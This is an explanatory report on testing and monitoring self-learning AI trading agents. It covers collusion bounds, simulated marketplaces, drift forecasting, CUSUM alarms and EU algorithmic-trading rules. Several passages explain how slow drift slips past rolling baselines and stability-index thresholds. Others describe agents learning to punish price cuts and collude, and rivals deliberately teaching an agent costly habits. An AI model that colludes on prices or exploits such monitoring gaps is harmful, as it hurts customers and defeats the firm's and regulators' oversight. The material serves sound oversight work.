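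2. By charging a fixed price *p*, the person would have earned *p* in every round in which all the rivals charged more than *p*. Since no fixed price can beat what the person earned, this can happen in at most 1/(*Np*) of the rounds.
3. With ten sellers, the rivals' lowest price can therefore exceed 0.5 in at most 20 per cent of rounds, and 0.2 in at most half of them. Adding up these limits over all prices gives an average market price of at most (1 + ln *N*)/*N*.

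Collina and colleagues prove a bound of this form for any seller who earned no more than the median profit.

| Sellers | Highest possible average price after one person takes over |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

How far prices fall depends on how the software punishes a cut. If it responds to any cut by charging 0 forever, prices fall to 0. With ten sellers, a threat to charge 0.10 would be enough to deter cuts, because a seller that kept undercutting that price would earn slightly less than its usual 0.10 a round. After a person takes over, the price would then stay near 0.10.

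The person must also replace a fairly ordinary seller, because a person who replaced a seller earning most of the profit might not bring prices down at all. When several people set prices by hand, the average price is at most *M*/*e*^(*M*−1), where *M* is the number of people, regardless of which sellers they replaced or how the software behaves. This limit is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

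This may help to explain why German petrol stations' margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing software. However, the model fits this market only loosely. With only two sellers, it allows the price to stay at 85 per cent of its maximum after one returns to manual pricing, and it assumes that all buyers go to the cheapest seller, which real drivers don't do.

High prices can also survive in the model if the software can identify which sellers are people and adjusts its strategy to them. In that case, prices are not guaranteed to fall, however many sellers there are. A regulator could not assume that a few human competitors would protect customers if the software could identify those competitors.

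Collina and colleagues derived average prices over many rounds and did not track how anyone's strategy changed. The result also depends on people learning well enough to have no regret. Someone who rarely checks rivals' prices, or who copies the software's price to avoid trouble, might not change prices.

### Users who switch between AI models

Customers can be the learners instead. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems in a simulated market where users' preferences change with experience. In its demonstration, ten simulated users ask seven language models factual questions. In each of 200 steps, five of the users each choose a model, mostly according to their current preferences but with some exploration, and then update their preferences according to whether the answer was correct.

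In each run, six models took part from the start and the seventh joined halfway through. The late model was Qwen3 in one run and DeepSeek V3.2 in the other. In an ordinary test, Qwen3 had been the most accurate of the seven and DeepSeek V3.2 had ranked fourth. All seven models were present in the second half of both runs, so the share of the questions that Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each received after joining late can be compared with the share each received when it had been there from the start.

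| Model | Share in second half, present from the start | Share in second half, joined halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 57.8% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Qwen3 did much better when users had already had time to discover it. Its lower share as a newcomer includes the steps when users were still trying it out, so it might have caught up in a longer run.

DeepSeek's share was small, and almost the same whether it arrived late or was present from the start, so its late arrival seems to have had little effect. Kim and colleagues take the small share as a sign that newcomers struggle when one model already dominates, but competition from more accurate models is a simpler explanation.

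This experiment did track the models' shares over the course of each run, and some fell almost to zero before recovering. But each measurement covers only 50 questions, so a model with a true share of 10 per cent would often appear to have 6 or 14 per cent by chance. Random fluctuations would also affect users' later preferences, so a few lucky answers could win a model more business for a while.

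No real people took part, and the models did not learn. The shares moved because the users changed their preferences, much as capital moves between fixed trading strategies. Kim and colleagues' wider framework would also let AI services adapt, for example by changing how they look up information to compete for users. If both sides learned at once, researchers could stop the services from adapting in one run and the users in another to see which side was driving the changes.

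## Testing how an agent develops instead of testing it once

Stopping one group of agents from learning can show which group is causing a change, but only if the change happens during the test. The result also depends on which other agents take part and on what the tested agent had learned beforehand. If a firm tests its trading agent only once, before deployment, all three can make the result misleading.

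### A test that ends too soon

Suppose an agent's pattern of trading lasts 200 days on average and is equally likely to end on any day, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it ends during a 30-day test is 1 − *e*^(−30/200), or about 14 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the test would have to run for 460 days.

If patterns lasted only 10 days on average, about 95 per cent of 30-day tests would include a break. A 30-day test with no break is therefore good evidence against patterns that short, but weak evidence against ones that last for months.

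A firm could instead run 15 copies of the agent for 30 days each, which would produce at least one break 89 per cent of the time. This works only if a break is as likely in the first month as in the tenth. If the agent has to fill its memory for 100 days before its behaviour changes, all 15 copies will look stable. One of Cliff's simulated markets took more than 1,000 days to return to its old strategies. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that any test covers only a finite part of an agent's life, so it can't prove that the agent will go on learning indefinitely. For the same reason, no test can prove that an agent will stay stable.

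### Opponents and starting points that mislead

Vytelingum described the Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) strategy in 2006, and for years researchers regarded it as the best published strategy for a continuous double auction. An AA trader uses recent trades to estimate the price at which supply equals demand. In 2015, Vach found that whether AA beat or lost to a rival strategy depended on the ratio of AA traders to rival traders in the market.

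Cliff followed this up in 2019 with more than 3.4 million simulated market sessions, reported in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*. He adapted AA to work with an order book and ran it alongside ZIP, Gode and Sunder's random trader, and Shaver. He systematically varied how many traders used each strategy.

| Market | Result |
|---|---|
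| Steady supply and demand, AA and ZIP only | AA traders earned more than ZIP traders when each were in the majority |
| Steady supply and demand, all four strategies | No meaningful difference in average profit |
| Prices that moved like those of real assets, all four strategies | AA came third, behind Shaver and ZIP |

Cliff thinks AA's designer had fitted it, perhaps unconsciously, to the usual experiment, in which supply and demand stay fixed apart from occasional jumps. That experimental design goes back to the economist Vernon Smith's experiments with people, published in 1962. Shaver's success also depends on other traders finding a sensible price that it can then improve on.

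Moving prices may not have caused AA's fall, because Cliff also changed how limit prices were distributed. They ranged from $0.10 to $1.90 in the steady markets, but in the markets with real price movements, all the buyers had one limit price and all the sellers had another, ten cents lower. His averages also give every mix of traders equal weight, whereas a firm needs to know how its agent will do in the mix it is about to join.

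The agent's own past matters too. A fresh copy is the easiest to test, but after a few months of trading the firm's agent is no longer fresh. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models on 346 rounds of assistant work spread over 30 simulated workdays. It also varied the memory system and the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and context. With the Claude Code harness, Haiku 4.5 passed 40 per cent of the rounds without memory, 46 per cent with the harness's own memory and 70 per cent with an added memory system called Mem0. But adding Mem0 to a different harness lowered a Qwen model's score from 71 to 63 per cent. A firm would need to test the model and harness together with a memory like the one the agent will have in use.

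### Measuring a path

For trajectory evaluation, Pacchiardi and colleagues write the system's internal state after turn *t* of session *s* as *z*ₛ,ₜ. After each turn, the system updates this state from the input it received, the output it produced and the feedback. For a trading agent, these might be the order book, its order and its profit.

The state of a language-model agent can include billions of weights and thousands of notes, so comparing two states item by item reveals little about behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise behaviour in a profile, *b*ₛ,ₜ, much as psychologists describe people by their traits. The profile covers the agent's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). A hypothetical market maker might develop as follows.

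| Day | Average forecast error | Spread in a calm market | Response when a rival narrows its spread by 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 cents | 4 cents | Narrows by 1 cent |
| 60 | 1.6 cents | 5 cents | Narrows by 2 cents |
| 120 | 1.5 cents | 7 cents | Narrows by 4 cents |

A test of forecasting alone would show steady improvement, but the other columns show that the agent has learned to charge more and to retaliate. The agent's behavior also depends on its tools, its permissions and particular facts it remembers, such as a customer's usual order size, none of which are part of its profile. If the firm doubles the agent's order limit, the agent may trade differently even though its profile hasn't changed.

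To get such a record before deployment, evaluators would build a sandbox and give the agent long experience in it, over many sessions and in parallel. They could write the inputs in advance, simulate users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next. In a market sandbox, the other traders would have to react to the agent.

At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the system's learning and measure its profile. Otherwise the system would learn from the test itself. A market maker that faced 100 staged price cuts, for example, might become more aggressive. With most software, the simplest method is to save a copy, test the copy, delete it and let the original carry on.

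The sandbox must also contain something to learn. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) requires tasks where a system starts well below the maximum score and early attempts reveal something useful for later ones, such as an opponent's strategy. If general training were enough to do well, a high score wouldn't show that the system had learned during the test. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that handing a system a ready-made history mainly tests whether it can look things up. It also describes tests that change the rules partway through and check whether the system corrects what it learned earlier, as a trading agent would need to do if it had stored a wrong lesson from a lucky trade.

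Jung and colleagues have built much of the software needed to test how an agent develops. It saves and restores an agent together with its memory, and runs the agent on a simulated clock that keeps real time while the agent works and skips the periods when nothing is happening, so a scenario that covers a month takes hours. The speedup would be smaller for an agent that trades round the clock, because there are few gaps to skip. None of the seven benchmarks they adapted is a market, and their main comparison gives one score for the whole 30 days, which doesn't show when behaviour changed.

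### Forecasting a change before it happens

The sandbox records can also serve as training data for a monitor, a program that forecasts an agent's behaviour. Each training example pairs the agent's state and its later experiences with the profile the evaluators measured afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues want monitors to report how uncertain each forecast is and to flag an agent that is becoming harder to predict.

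They cite one working example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave the model Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a psychopath. They then measured how likely the model was to answer in the same character. Their formula treats each example as evidence, with later examples counting for less:

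log odds of the new behaviour = *b* + *k* × *N*^(1 − α)

Here *N* is the number of examples, *b* reflects how likely the behaviour was at the start, and *k* and α set how fast the evidence builds up. Suppose a trading agent followed this formula with *b* = −4.6, *k* = 0.7 and α = 0.5, and each example was a past trade in which buying after a price fall had been profitable.

| Examples | Log odds | Chance that it buys after the next fall |
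|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 4 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 16 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 36 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 64 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 92% |

An evaluator who stopped after four examples would see an agent that almost never buys after a fall. But the log odds of buying rise linearly with the square root of *N*. If α is already known, readings at 4 and 16 examples are enough to forecast that the agent will buy after a fall more often than not after about 43 examples.

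Bigelow and colleagues' predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five sets of questions, but their task was easier than forecasting a trader. They also changed the model's internal activations directly, by varying amounts, and tested the formula on amounts they had left out when fitting it. They did not predict the end of a learning curve from its beginning alone. Their examples also all pointed the same way, whereas a trader sees some price falls that reverse and others that continue.

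### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A monitor measures an agent's state with some error, and its forecasts are useful only while that error stays small. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially, at a rate that mathematicians call the maximal Lyapunov exponent, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) explains in a study of language models. If *L* is this rate and *d* is the initial error, the error after *t* days is *d* × *e*^(*Lt*). It reaches *D*, the largest error that the firm can tolerate, after

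ln(*D*/*d*)/*L* days

With *d* = 0.001, *D* = 0.1 and an invented growth rate of 0.1 a day, the forecast is useful for 46 days. Measuring the agent ten times more precisely extends this to 69 days, and each further tenfold improvement adds another 23. To forecast a year ahead, the firm would need an initial error of about 10⁻¹⁷, which is smaller than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent for numbers near 1. Halving the growth rate would help more, doubling the original 46 days to 92.

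A firm doesn't have to forecast a whole year at once, however. If it measures the agent again every month, each forecast starts with a small error, which is one reason to keep monitoring agents after deployment. Some things also remain predictable despite chaos. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given day next July, but they know roughly how hot July gets. Similarly, a firm might be able to predict the range of spreads its agent will quote over a year without knowing the spread on any one day.

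Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that chaos is plausible in systems that keep learning, but they don't claim that anyone has shown it to be common. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) points to rounding errors that differ between computers, and cites a finding that minor changes to prompts turned 13.78 per cent of a model's correct answers into wrong ones. But an agent can give one wrong answer and recover the next day, and the formula above applies only if a small difference keeps growing.

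A more direct test would run two almost identical agents in copies of the same simulated market, with the same random events, and plot the logarithm of the distance between their strategies. Under chaos, the plot rises in a straight line until the distance is large. In continuous matching pennies, players on neighbouring loops also move apart, because the loops take slightly different times to complete, but the gap grows only in proportion to time, so forecasts stay useful for much longer. One pair that separates exponentially is enough to show chaos, but finding only pairs that stay close doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

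### Why good endings don't rule out bad ones

An agent may also have several attractors, each with its own basin (the starting states that lead to it). Suppose 100 sandbox runs of a market maker all end with it quoting reasonable spreads. If the runs randomly sample the conditions that the deployed agents will meet, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3 per cent of agents will end up behaving badly. In a firm with 10,000 agents, that could still be up to about 300.

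A more serious problem is that the sample is unlikely to be random. Cliff's sellers all learned urgent strategies when they started at zero, but when they started at random points, a few settled on patient strategies that were less profitable. Another thousand runs from zero might never have revealed the patient strategies. A single run can prove that a bad attractor exists, but proving that none exists requires knowing where every possible state leads. The basins may even interlock so finely that a start very close to a good one leads to a bad attractor.

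Chance events sometimes knock an agent out of a bad attractor, but the market's reaction can also keep it there, as when many agents buy after price falls and their buying makes that rule profitable. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that an attacker could deliberately look for bad basins, and that the resulting behaviour could long outlast the attack. In a market, a rival might accept small losses on trades designed to teach an agent a costly habit.

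One way for evaluators to search for such states is to give the agent a bad strategy, for example by putting notes in its memory that favour very wide spreads, and then let it learn normally. If it returns to reasonable spreads every time, that state is probably not an attractor under those conditions. If it keeps the bad strategy, the evaluators have found a problem that runs from a fresh start might never reveal, however many they do.

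### Agents that are easier to test

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows how severe either obstacle is for a given system. They recommend gathering evidence now from existing systems, then designing new ones to be more predictable. They suggest four designs, each of which has a drawback in a shared market.

| Design | Intended benefit | Difficulty in a shared market |
|---|---|---|
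| Updates that make different states more alike | Small errors shrink | Other learners can make them grow again |
| A built-in drive to avoid surprises | Steadier behaviour | The agent may stay with a poor strategy |
| A limit on how much experience can accumulate | Forecasts stay within their useful range | The agent loses useful lessons |
| A pause or return to an earlier state when forecasts fail | Unwanted learning stops | The other agents have changed in the meantime |

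The two retraining firms described earlier illustrate the first difficulty, because each firm's model was stable alone but not when both retrained together. A developer who builds an agent that is predictable on its own therefore may not be able to promise that it will be predictable among other agents.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider repeating the full set of tests after every learning step. They reject this for general-purpose assistants, which learn separately for each user and can do too many different things to test each time. But a trading firm that runs a few agents on one kind of task, and has them learn overnight, may be able to test each new version before the market opens.

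### Playing against earlier opponents

A firm that retests its agent every month also has to account for changes in the agent's rivals. If profits are flat, the agent may have learned nothing, or it may have improved as fast as they have.

Testers can tell these cases apart with saved versions of the agent. Suppose an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors changes its favourite move every month, and the testers play each version against the first three.

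| Version | Against January | Against February | Against March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (rock) | Draws | Loses | Wins |
| February (paper) | Wins | Draws | Loses |
| March (scissors) | Loses | Wins | Draws |
| April (rock) | Draws | Loses | Wins |

April's results are the same as January's, so the agent has gone round in a circle, even though every version beat the one before it. This comparison doesn't require reading the agent's code, so it would have helped with the evolving programs that Alexandrov and colleagues studied, in which the same behaviour could return in different code.

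Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish between progress against current competitors, against both current and earlier ones, and against ones the agent has never met. They report that previous experiments in competitive evolution had not shown long-term progress against unfamiliar competitors. The competitors usually kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. A firm should therefore also test its agent against traders that took no part in its training.

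In a market, the "opponent" is a mix of traders, so the testers would have to save the entire simulated market each month. They would also have to decide whether the old traders may learn during the test. If the old traders can't learn, the result measures how well the new strategy does against the old ones, but if they can, it also depends on how quickly they adapt to an unfamiliar rival. On a real exchange, the firm can save only its own agent and must build a model of everyone else. The firm also can't run an old version of its agent if a supplier has withdrawn the language model that version used.

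### Replacing one company at a time

An agent can do well at its rivals' expense or leave them better off. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a simulated 500-day market of eight companies. Each company started with $500,000 and had a language-model agent in charge of prices, stock, marketing and investment. The agents could revise their decisions once a week. Their conversations were wiped every week, but they kept their notes, so what they learned could change their strategies.

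The researchers first ran the market with all eight language models. They then ran it again with one model replaced by Rule, a program that follows a fixed policy. The replacement had the same company and the same programmed economic conditions, and the other seven agents were free to adapt to it. The comparison gives three numbers:

- the private effect, which is the agent's final score minus Rule's score at the same company
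- the effect on others, which is the rivals' total score with the agent minus their total score with Rule
- the market effect, which is the sum of the two

The score is a company's final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what it started with. Yan and colleagues replaced each of the eight models in turn and repeated everything under three sets of economic conditions. The table gives the averages in thousands of dollars.

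| Agent | Private effect | Effect on others | Market effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

Astra and Sol improved their own companies' results by similar amounts but had opposite effects on their rivals. Sol won more customers and spent more on marketing. Its rivals lost about $1,066,000 in revenue and cut their spending by $882,000. Astra's rivals lost $437,000 in revenue but cut their spending by $793,000. Scoring only each agent's own profit would not have shown this difference.

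Some of the poor results may have little to do with strategy. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to complete about a quarter of its weekly decisions, mostly because it ran out of its allotted replies, words or time. In those weeks its old policies stayed in effect.

The overall ranking held up well. When Yan and colleagues ran one set of conditions three times, the averages put Rule and the eight models in the same order as the main results. The effect of one particular agent on another was much less stable. In those three runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by +$147,000, +$359,000 and −$231,000. (The repeats also relaxed a limit on how much Astra and Sol could write, so they were not exact copies.)

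Of the 56 possible effects of one agent on another, only four had an average larger than their standard deviation over five observations. Yan and colleagues call these four comparatively stable but do not claim they are statistically significant. Their caution is justified, because if no agent had any lasting effect on another, and the five observations were independent and normally distributed, about five of the 56 would pass this test by chance. The results also depend on the choice of replacement. When the replacement was a company that never changed its initial policies, rather than Rule, only 33 of the 56 effects kept their direction, compared with the 28 expected by chance.

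*CEO Arena* scores each company at the end, so it doesn't measure how an agent develops along the way. A firm could adapt the design by replacing its June agent with the January version instead of with Rule. The private effect would then show whether five months of learning had made the agent more profitable, and the effect on others would show whether any extra profit came from its rivals.

### What these tests cost

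Cliff's 3.4 million sessions took a couple of weeks, because his traders were small programs and he could run many sessions at once on rented computers. The 53 markets in *CEO Arena* used at least 8.25 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write), or about 156 million per market. At that rate, 3.4 million sessions would use about 530 trillion tokens.

More precision also requires more runs. If the effect of one agent on another has a standard deviation of $120,000 from run to run, it takes 36 repeats to bring the standard error of the average down to $20,000. Repeating all nine line-ups of companies 36 times would take 324 markets and about 50 billion tokens. Testing saved versions multiplies the number of runs again, because twelve monthly versions of an agent in twelve saved markets make 144 combinations before any repeats.

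A firm with a limited budget could run simple trading programs through very large numbers of markets to find the starting states and mixes of traders that cause problems, then use most of its language-model runs on those. This assumes that the conditions that cause problems for simple programs also cause them for language models. To check this, the firm would need to run language models under some other conditions too.

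## Monitoring deployed agents and the rules that require it

Tests before deployment cover only some of the opponents, starting points and months a trading agent will face, so a firm that lets its agent keep learning also has to monitor it after deployment. The average spread of the market maker discussed earlier rose from 4 cents in January to 7 cents in June. A monitoring system should detect the change well before June and show whether the agent or the market has changed.

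### What to log

To find out why the agent quoted 7 cents, the firm must be able to repeat the decision. For each quote, it needs to store everything the agent read (prices, waiting orders, its own holdings and any text in its prompt), the model version and settings, the agent's internal state, and the quote itself. It must also store the trades and profit that followed, because the agent learns from them.

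The internal state of a language-model agent can be large, so saving all of it every few minutes would be wasteful. The firm can save one full copy a day and record each change, such as a new note, together with the trade that prompted it. If the agent developed a habit of buying after prices fall, an investigator could then trace that habit to the lucky trade that started it.

A separate log should record what people did. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that investment firms in the EU must timestamp, approve and record every material change to a trading algorithm.

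### Running a frozen copy beside the live agent

The firm also needs a baseline for today's behaviour. A saved copy of the January agent is a better baseline than January's average spread. The firm switches off the copy's learning, feeds it the same inputs as the live agent, and records what it would have quoted. It can do this every day instead of only once in June.

Suppose that in June the live agent quotes 7 cents and the frozen copy, given the same inputs, quotes 5.5. The copy quoted 4 cents in January and its rule hasn't changed since, so June's conditions account for 1.5 cents of the live agent's 3-cent increase. The remaining 1.5 cents is the difference between the two agents.

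This split depends on which month's data the firm uses. If the June agent quotes 5 cents on January's recorded data, the change in the agent accounts for only 1 cent in January's market. The agent may have learned to react more strongly to turbulence, in which case no single number describes how far it has drifted.

A more serious weakness is that the copy's orders never reach the exchange. A market maker that has bought too much normally lowers its quotes to sell. If the copy reads the live agent's holdings, the firm learns what January's rule would do in a position that June's rule created. If the copy keeps imaginary holdings of its own, the firm has to decide which of its quotes would have led to trades, and within days the two agents may be in quite different positions.

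Comparing profits is harder still, because the rivals in recorded data can't respond to the copy's quotes. The copy's narrower spread appears to win customers at no cost, but real rivals might have narrowed their own spreads, especially if they had learned to punish price cuts as Calvano's sellers did. The copy can therefore show that the agent's quotes have changed, but not that the firm would earn more by going back to the old ones.

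If rivals widened their spreads in response to the live agent, the agent may also have caused part of the 1.5 cents that the comparison attributes to the market.

A firm could get better evidence by letting the frozen copy trade for real during a randomly chosen share of trading hours, say 5 per cent. The copy would then have real customers and profits, but its rivals would still have adapted mainly to the agent that trades the rest of the time.

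### Adding up small deviations

The firm must decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. If the alarm requires a single day's spread to be three standard deviations above normal, a small lasting change might go unnoticed for a long time. The cumulative-sum test, which engineers have used since the 1950s to monitor production lines, adds up small deviations instead.

Each day, the firm subtracts the baseline average from the latest spread and divides by the baseline standard deviation, which gives a standardised deviation *z*. It then updates a running total *S*:

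new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *z* − 0.5)

An alarm sounds when *S* reaches 5. Because of the 0.5, *S* tends to fall back towards zero when nothing has changed and to climb once the average has risen by more than half a standard deviation. In this example, the baseline average is 4 cents and the standard deviation is 0.5 cents.

| Day | Spread (cents) | *z* | *z* − 0.5 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
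| 1 | 4.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

The alarm sounds on day 9, although no single day was even two standard deviations above the baseline.

How long the test takes to sound, rightly or wrongly, depends on how far the true average has moved. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation for the average wait is

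(*e*^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1)/(2*d*²)

where *d* is the average standardised deviation minus 0.5. The number *b* is the alarm level plus 1.166, which allows for the total usually overshooting the level when it crosses. With an alarm level of 5, *b* is 6.166. If nothing has changed, *d* is −0.5 and the wait is (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 days. (More exact calculations give about 930. When *d* is zero, the formula reduces to *b*².)

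| True rise in the average, in standard deviations | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 938 days |
| 0.25 | 142 days |
| 0.5 | 38 days |
| 1 | 10 days |
| 2 | 4 days |

The test raises a false alarm once in nearly four years of trading days on average, and it takes about two weeks of trading to detect a rise of one standard deviation. The time between false alarms varies widely, however, and the chance of at least one in the first year is about 24 per cent.

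False alarms also become more frequent as a firm monitors more agents and measures. A firm that tracks 12 measures for each of 20 agents, and looks for both rises and falls, keeps 480 running totals. It can expect a false alarm about every two trading days, and its staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Raising the alarm level from 5 to 8 reduces false alarms to about one every 40 days, but increases the average wait to detect a rise of one standard deviation from 10 to 16 days.

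The test works better on the gap between the live agent and its frozen copy, because conditions that affect both agents alike largely cancel out. If the gap normally has a standard deviation of only 0.1 cents, a change of half a cent is five standard deviations, and the alarm should sound after two days instead of ten.

### Poor baselines and repeated data

These figures apply when the firm knows the agent's normal average exactly. If it estimates the average from only 20 days of data, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.22 standard deviations (1/√20). When the estimate is too low by that amount, an unchanged agent always seems slightly above normal, and the average wait for a false alarm falls from 938 days to about 170.

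A firm might keep its baseline current by using a rolling average, such as that of the previous 50 days. Suppose the spread widens by 0.005 cents a day, or 0.01 standard deviations. The data in the rolling baseline are on average 25.5 days old, so the spread is always about 0.26 standard deviations above the baseline. That is less than the 0.5 that the test subtracts, so apart from random variation the total stays at zero. After a year the spread has grown by about 1.3 cents without setting off the alarm. Against a fixed baseline, the same rise would set off the alarm on day 82, even without random variation.

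A 50-day rolling baseline can hide any steady rise slower than about 0.02 standard deviations a day, or up to 2.5 cents a year for this market maker. Random variation would still trigger an occasional alarm, but anyone who investigated would find the spread only slightly above its recent average. It is safer to keep a fixed baseline and replace it only after someone has tested and approved the current agent.

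Observations that are not independent cause the opposite problem. Suppose the firm checks the spread twice a day, but the agent changes it only once a day. Each deviation then enters the total twice, so an alarm level of 5 has the same effect as a level of 2.5 with daily checks. The average wait for a false alarm, by the formula, drops from 938 days to 69. Real spreads seldom repeat exactly, but turbulent days tend to cluster, which has a similar but milder effect.

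The firm can reduce this problem by averaging over longer periods, or by counting only the part of each deviation that the previous day's value did not predict. It can also run the test on data from a past period when it knows the agent was stable, count the false alarms, and raise the alarm threshold until they are rare enough.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath proposes the Agent Stability Index for changes in a language-model agent that don't show up in any one number, such as a spread. The index combines 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent is perfectly stable.

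| Group of three measures | Weight | What they track |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Answers to equivalent questions, steps of reasoning, and how well confidence matches accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, and division of work |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, and how often people have to step in |

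The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then covers windows of 50 interactions, and an alarm sounds when it is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

For a market maker that quotes through a trading tool, the spread would be one of the tool's settings. The measure of those settings carries a third of the tool group's weight. If it fell from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the index would still be about 0.92. If all three tool measures fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't below the threshold. An agent could therefore completely change how it quotes without triggering an alarm, so a trading firm would still have to track the spread separately.

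Rath reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and that drifting systems completed 51 per cent of their tasks, compared with 87 per cent for stable ones. These results come from 847 simulated workflows, so the speed of the decline depends on the simulation's assumptions about agent behaviour. They do not show how often deployed agents drift. The index is best treated as a list of things worth measuring, because its weights and threshold still need testing on real records.

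### What to do after an alarm

The firm can start with the easiest checks, which are whether a price feed has failed and whether a new version appears in the release log. It can then compare the live agent with the frozen copy. If both agents' quotes have moved by the same amount, the live agent probably hasn't changed, but the firm's earlier tests may no longer describe the current market.

When an agent has changed, someone has to judge whether the change is bad, because an agent that has learned to forecast better will also set off alarms. If the change is unwelcome, the firm can stop the agent's learning while it continues to trade, but this leaves the unwelcome strategy in place. The firm can also go back to the last approved version, though that version may do badly against rivals that have since adapted. A third option is to take the agent off the market. Withdrawing a large market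 maker widens spreads for everyone else, most of all if the same turbulence sets off alarms at several firms and they all withdraw their agents together.

Rath suggests three gentler responses: condensing the agent's memory regularly, passing work to more stable agents while wiping the memory of unstable ones, and adding examples of the agent's early behaviour to its prompt. In the simulations these reduced drift by 52, 63 and 70 per cent respectively. Adding early examples could also undo useful learning, because it pulls the agent back towards how it first behaved.

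Firms also have limits that take effect before anyone investigates an alarm. ESMA expects them to block orders that exceed set limits on price, value, volume, number of messages or repeated execution, and traders may not override these blocks on their own. The limits are good at stopping an order for a million shares that should have been for a thousand, but they do little about slow drift, because a spread that has grown from 4 to 7 cents would fall well within any normal price limit.

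### Measures that need several firms' orders

A firm can follow all these steps and still miss a change in the market as a whole. Suppose 20 firms each have a net order (purchases minus sales) that varies from one five-minute period to the next with the same standard deviation, σ. If the average correlation between two firms' orders is *r*, their combined order has a standard deviation of

σ√(20(1 + 19*r*))

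| Average correlation between firms | Standard deviation of the combined order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5σ |
| 0.1 | 7.6σ |
| 0.3 | 11.6σ |
| 0.5 | 14.5σ |

If the agents gradually learn to buy and sell at the same times, and the correlation between their orders rises from 0 to 0.3, the swings in their combined orders become 2.6 times as large. Each firm's own orders vary as much as before, so their sizes wouldn't set off an alarm. Someone has to compare the firms' orders to see the change.

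Correlation can rise without strategies converging, because traders with fixed rules also buy together after good news. A supervisor could control for this by asking every firm each year what its agent would do in the same set of invented market situations. If the answers grew more alike, the news could not be the reason.

Counting how many firms use the same model is easier but less reliable. In the live market that Barton and colleagues studied, thousands of agents used the same model, but usually some were buying a token while others were selling it.

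Other useful measures also depend on data from several firms. One is how strongly each firm's quotes react when a rival changes its quotes, which would help reveal whether agents have learned to punish price cuts. Another is how many market makers would stop quoting at the same level of volatility. For example, ten firms may each have a sensible rule for withdrawing, but only someone who knows all ten rules can see that seven of the firms would withdraw on the same day.

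An exchange sees every order in its own market but not what the same firms do elsewhere. Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange through the broker's own systems, and ESMA expects these brokers to monitor all such orders in real time. A large broker could therefore compare many clients' agents, though its duty is to stop harmful orders, not to look for similar strategies.

### What European rules require

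In the EU, the main rules come from MiFID II, a law on financial markets, and RTS 6, a regulation that details MiFID II's requirements for algorithmic trading. They cover any program that automatically decides something about an order, such as its price, size or timing, though neither specifically addresses AI. ESMA notes that professional trading without such programs is now the exception.

Firms must test an algorithm before they deploy it and again after every material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. It lists retraining or modifying a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. This approach works well for scheduled retraining but much less well for an agent that updates itself after every trade, because a firm can't retest the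 agent thousands of times a day.

ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an agent's nightly updates each widen the spread by 0.03 cents, and the firm retests only when an update changes it by at least 0.1 cents. No update triggers a test, but after 100 nights the spread has grown by 3 cents. This is the rolling-baseline problem again, and the firm can fix it the same way, by comparing each version with the last one it tested instead of the previous night's.

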